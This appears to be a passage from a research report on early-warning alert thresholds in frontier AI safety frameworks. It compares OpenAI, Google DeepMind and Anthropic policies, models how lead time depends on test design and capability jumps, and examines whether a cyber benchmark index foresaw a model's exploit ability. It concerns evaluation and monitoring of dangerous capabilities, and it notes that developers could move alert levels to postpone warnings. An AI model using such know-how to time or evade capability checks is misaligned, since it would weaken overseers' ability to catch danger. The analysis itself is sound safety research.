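OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests how disruptive that work can be without enough warning. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that Astra might be Critical, four weeks after its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated its newest models High. The company reached this view after a few days of evaluations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

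Eleven days after that, much of this work was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and postponed its largest planned run, partly because of a separate breach of the AI platform Hugging Face. The new monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

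OpenAI's positive finding came 25 days after the first announcement, but the lead time was probably close to zero, because the warning came from tests of the same model that turned out to be over the threshold. OpenAI still had time before release, which helps against misuse by customers but not against theft of the weights or accidents during training, since those can happen as soon as the model exists. OpenAI had done better with biology in June 2025, when it described its planned safeguards while its models were still approaching the High level.

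### Alert levels and test schedules in current frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the most explicit alert system. For each of its main capability thresholds, the company defines an "alert threshold" meant to flag a model that might reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. In the first version, in 2024, the company explained that it needed a safety buffer because of the gap between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the capability threshold, and the company draws up a response plan. It may also test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

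The company conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. After each round of post-training, it checks whether the new version needs another full assessment. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds with their own proportionate safeguards. These cover weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research and misalignment, but not yet cyberattacks.

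The framework gives no numbers for the alert levels. If a model reaches an alert level but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the capability threshold, the company can change that level. This is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but a company could also use it to postpone every warning. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened unless the company published the old and new levels.

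Anthropic's first policy had a numerical buffer. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) away from a threshold, and the company planned to test at least every fourfold increase. In the example year from its current policy, effective compute grows ninefold, so a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months and a fourfold increase takes 7.6. A model that fell just short of the alert level at one test would therefore be 2.2 months from the threshold at the next. Because the buffer is fixed in compute rather than time, doubling the rate of progress would cut this to 1.1 months.

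Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In reviewing the first year, the company found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that existing methods could not predict it with confidence. It also lengthened the interval for testing post-training improvements from three months to six, because frequent rounds had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. At a growth rate of 1 logit every six months, the longer interval reduces the warning by up to 0.5 logits, so the improved tests would have to elicit at least that much more ability to compensate.

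The July 2026 version of the policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Anthropic acknowledges that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research may be sensible, but has not adopted any. The existing threshold can give some lead time because expected progress counts toward it as well as observed progress. Zinner reports that Anthropic warned investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold before declaring that it had.

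The High level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) can serve as an alert level for Critical, since the framework has no separate one. OpenAI runs frequent automated tests and occasional expert "deep dives", which check that the automated tests measure the right things. A High rating alone is a poor guide to when a model will reach Critical, because it covers models that have only just reached High as well as those about to reach Critical.

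### Three warning rules for one task

Suppose a harmful task has ten independent steps, each with a difficulty of 0 under the Rasch formula. A model that passes each step with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. The newest model's ability is 0 at month 0 and rises by 1 logit every six months. The developer considers a model dangerous if it completes the task at least half the time.

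| Month | Ability | Chance of passing a step | Chance of completing the task | Chance of any success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 4.4% | 36% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 82% | 13% | 76% |
| 12 | 2 | 88% | 28% | 96% |
| 15.8 | 2.63 | 93% | 50% | 99.9% |

A cut at 50% whole-task success gives no warning, because it is the definition of danger itself.

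A developer could instead sound the alert if the model completes the task at least once in ten attempts. The alert would have an even chance of sounding at month 7, when the model's success rate reaches 6.7%, almost nine months before the model becomes dangerous. But the warning is this long only if an attacker has just one attempt. An attacker with ten attempts would also have an even chance of success at month 7, so the rule would give no warning of that attack.

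An alert at 50% success per step comes at month 0, almost 16 months before the crossing, and gives the developer a trend to extrapolate. But if the developer tests each step 30 times at month 0 and again at month 3, chance variation alone could put the forecast crossing anywhere from about month 11 to month 40. The developer would know that it should start preparing, but not how quickly.

The earlier alerts bring more false alarms. If progress stopped at an ability of 1, the model would complete the task at most 4.4% of the time, yet the per-step alert would already have gone off. If progress were four times slower, this alert would come more than five years early, and safeguards designed then might be out of date by the time the developer needed them. The alert would also go off for a model that always passes the five easy steps and never passes the five hard ones. The developer could avoid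 this by requiring a 50% pass rate on the hardest step instead of on average.

Luck or faulty grading can set off the ten-attempt rule. The chance of an alert at month 3 is 8% with one task, but the chance of at least one alert is 83% with 20 independent tasks of this kind. A developer can follow up an alert with 100 more attempts, which should produce about one success at month 3 and about seven at month 7. The 50% cut rarely triggers early. If it required five successes in ten attempts, the chance of an alert at month 9 would be below 1%.

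### A sudden jump between tests

Now suppose the developer tests every three months, and a training breakthrough at month 4 adds 2 logits at once. Ability rises from 0.67 to 2.67, and the chance of completing the task rises from 1.6% to 51%. The model becomes dangerous immediately, two months before the next test.

| Alert rule | Lead time with steady progress | Lead time with the jump |
|---|---|---|
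| Whole-task success of 50% | −2.2 months | −2 months |
| Any success in ten attempts | Usually about 7 months | Usually −2 months |
| Success of 50% per step | 15.8 months | 4 months |

The ten-attempt rule has only a 9% chance of giving a warning before the jump. Its alert level is 1.46 logits below the threshold, so a 2-logit jump can carry a model past both at once. The per-step alert level is 2.63 logits below the threshold, which is more than this jump can cover. Monthly tests would have revealed the jump sooner, but only after it happened.

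A developer therefore needs a buffer that is long enough in months and larger than the biggest jump it considers plausible between tests. Past progress may be a poor guide to how big that jump could be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale as a possibility that limits its analysis of misalignment.

### Where to spend the testing effort

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, propose a general model of how late a developer discovers a crossing. They place danger on a single scale, y, and order tests by the level of danger each can detect. The detection rate r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If a model's true level is y_t and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests have missed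 the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

With a constant detection rate k, this equals e^(−k(y_t − y*)), and the developer underestimates the danger by about 1/k on average. On a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, a developer with a detection rate of 2 detects the crossing about 0.5 units late. With a rate of 0.5, the developer detects it about 1.5 units late and has an 8% chance of still not having detected it when the model reaches level 10.

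Tests for dangers beyond the threshold matter a great deal. If nobody has built good tests above level 6, so that the rate falls to 0.1 there, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 9% for the developer with the better tests and 41% for the other. If the tests are instead weak up to level 6 and strong above it, the developer discovers the crossing about one unit later and badly underestimates its models until then.

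Bova and colleagues also simulate a developer that cuts its investment in new tests under competitive pressure. The early tests keep its estimates accurate for a while, so the effect of the cuts becomes visible only after models exceed what those tests can measure. In the simulation, this happens just past the danger threshold.

Their main advice is to divide a limited budget between tests near the estimated level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. In the ten-step example, this means testing the individual steps as well as the whole task. A developer that tests only near the current level uses underestimates of past models to decide where to test next, so its errors accumulate. A developer that tests only at the threshold can't see a trend toward it and will miss any harm that begins at a lower level. They also advise starting early, because a developer that waits must build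 its tests faster and with less information about the trend.

The advice is plausible, but a developer can't use the model to set an actual budget. The model assumes that tests never give false positives, so a more sensitive test is always better and an alert can never come too early. It measures delays in units of danger, which developers can convert to months only if they know how fast danger is rising. It also puts all dangers on one scale. Bova and colleagues looked at two real sets of evaluations and could not infer the detection rates from the published results.

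### Did a cyber index foresee Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is a real test case for whether a continuous scale gives earlier warning. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, using a modified version of the method behind its general capability index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

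From the steady rise, a developer could have seen that models were getting closer to dangerous exploit development. All-or-nothing results gave less warning. In "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. The ten-attempt rule would therefore have given its first alert on this task only after a model could already complete the attack. The institute also counts the steps a model completes, which can show progress among models that never finish.

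But a developer that extrapolated the trend would have expected exploit development at this level around November 2026, and it arrived in April. To have three months to build safeguards, the developer would have needed to set its alert level 10 months of normal progress below the danger level, or 16 months to allow for the upper end of Epoch AI's interval. These figures also assume that the straight line continues beyond the scores observed so far, so a different scale could have given a different date.

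The index also did not exist in April. Epoch AI published it in June, after new benchmarks had shown the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On many older benchmarks, both models scored so close to the maximum that they looked similar. One of the new benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives up to 16 points for the degree of control a model gains over a browser's JavaScript engine. Partial scores like these could have revealed progress among earlier models that rarely gained full control, if someone had built the benchmark in time.

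The advance in finding weaknesses may have been smaller than the advance in exploiting them. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to companies that were securing their software, so the increase could come from more searching rather than better searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

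Epoch AI found that no public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code was still hard enough to settle the question. OpenAI's Critical level covers both finding and exploiting weaknesses, so a developer that tracked only an index of exploit development would have had no trend for finding them.
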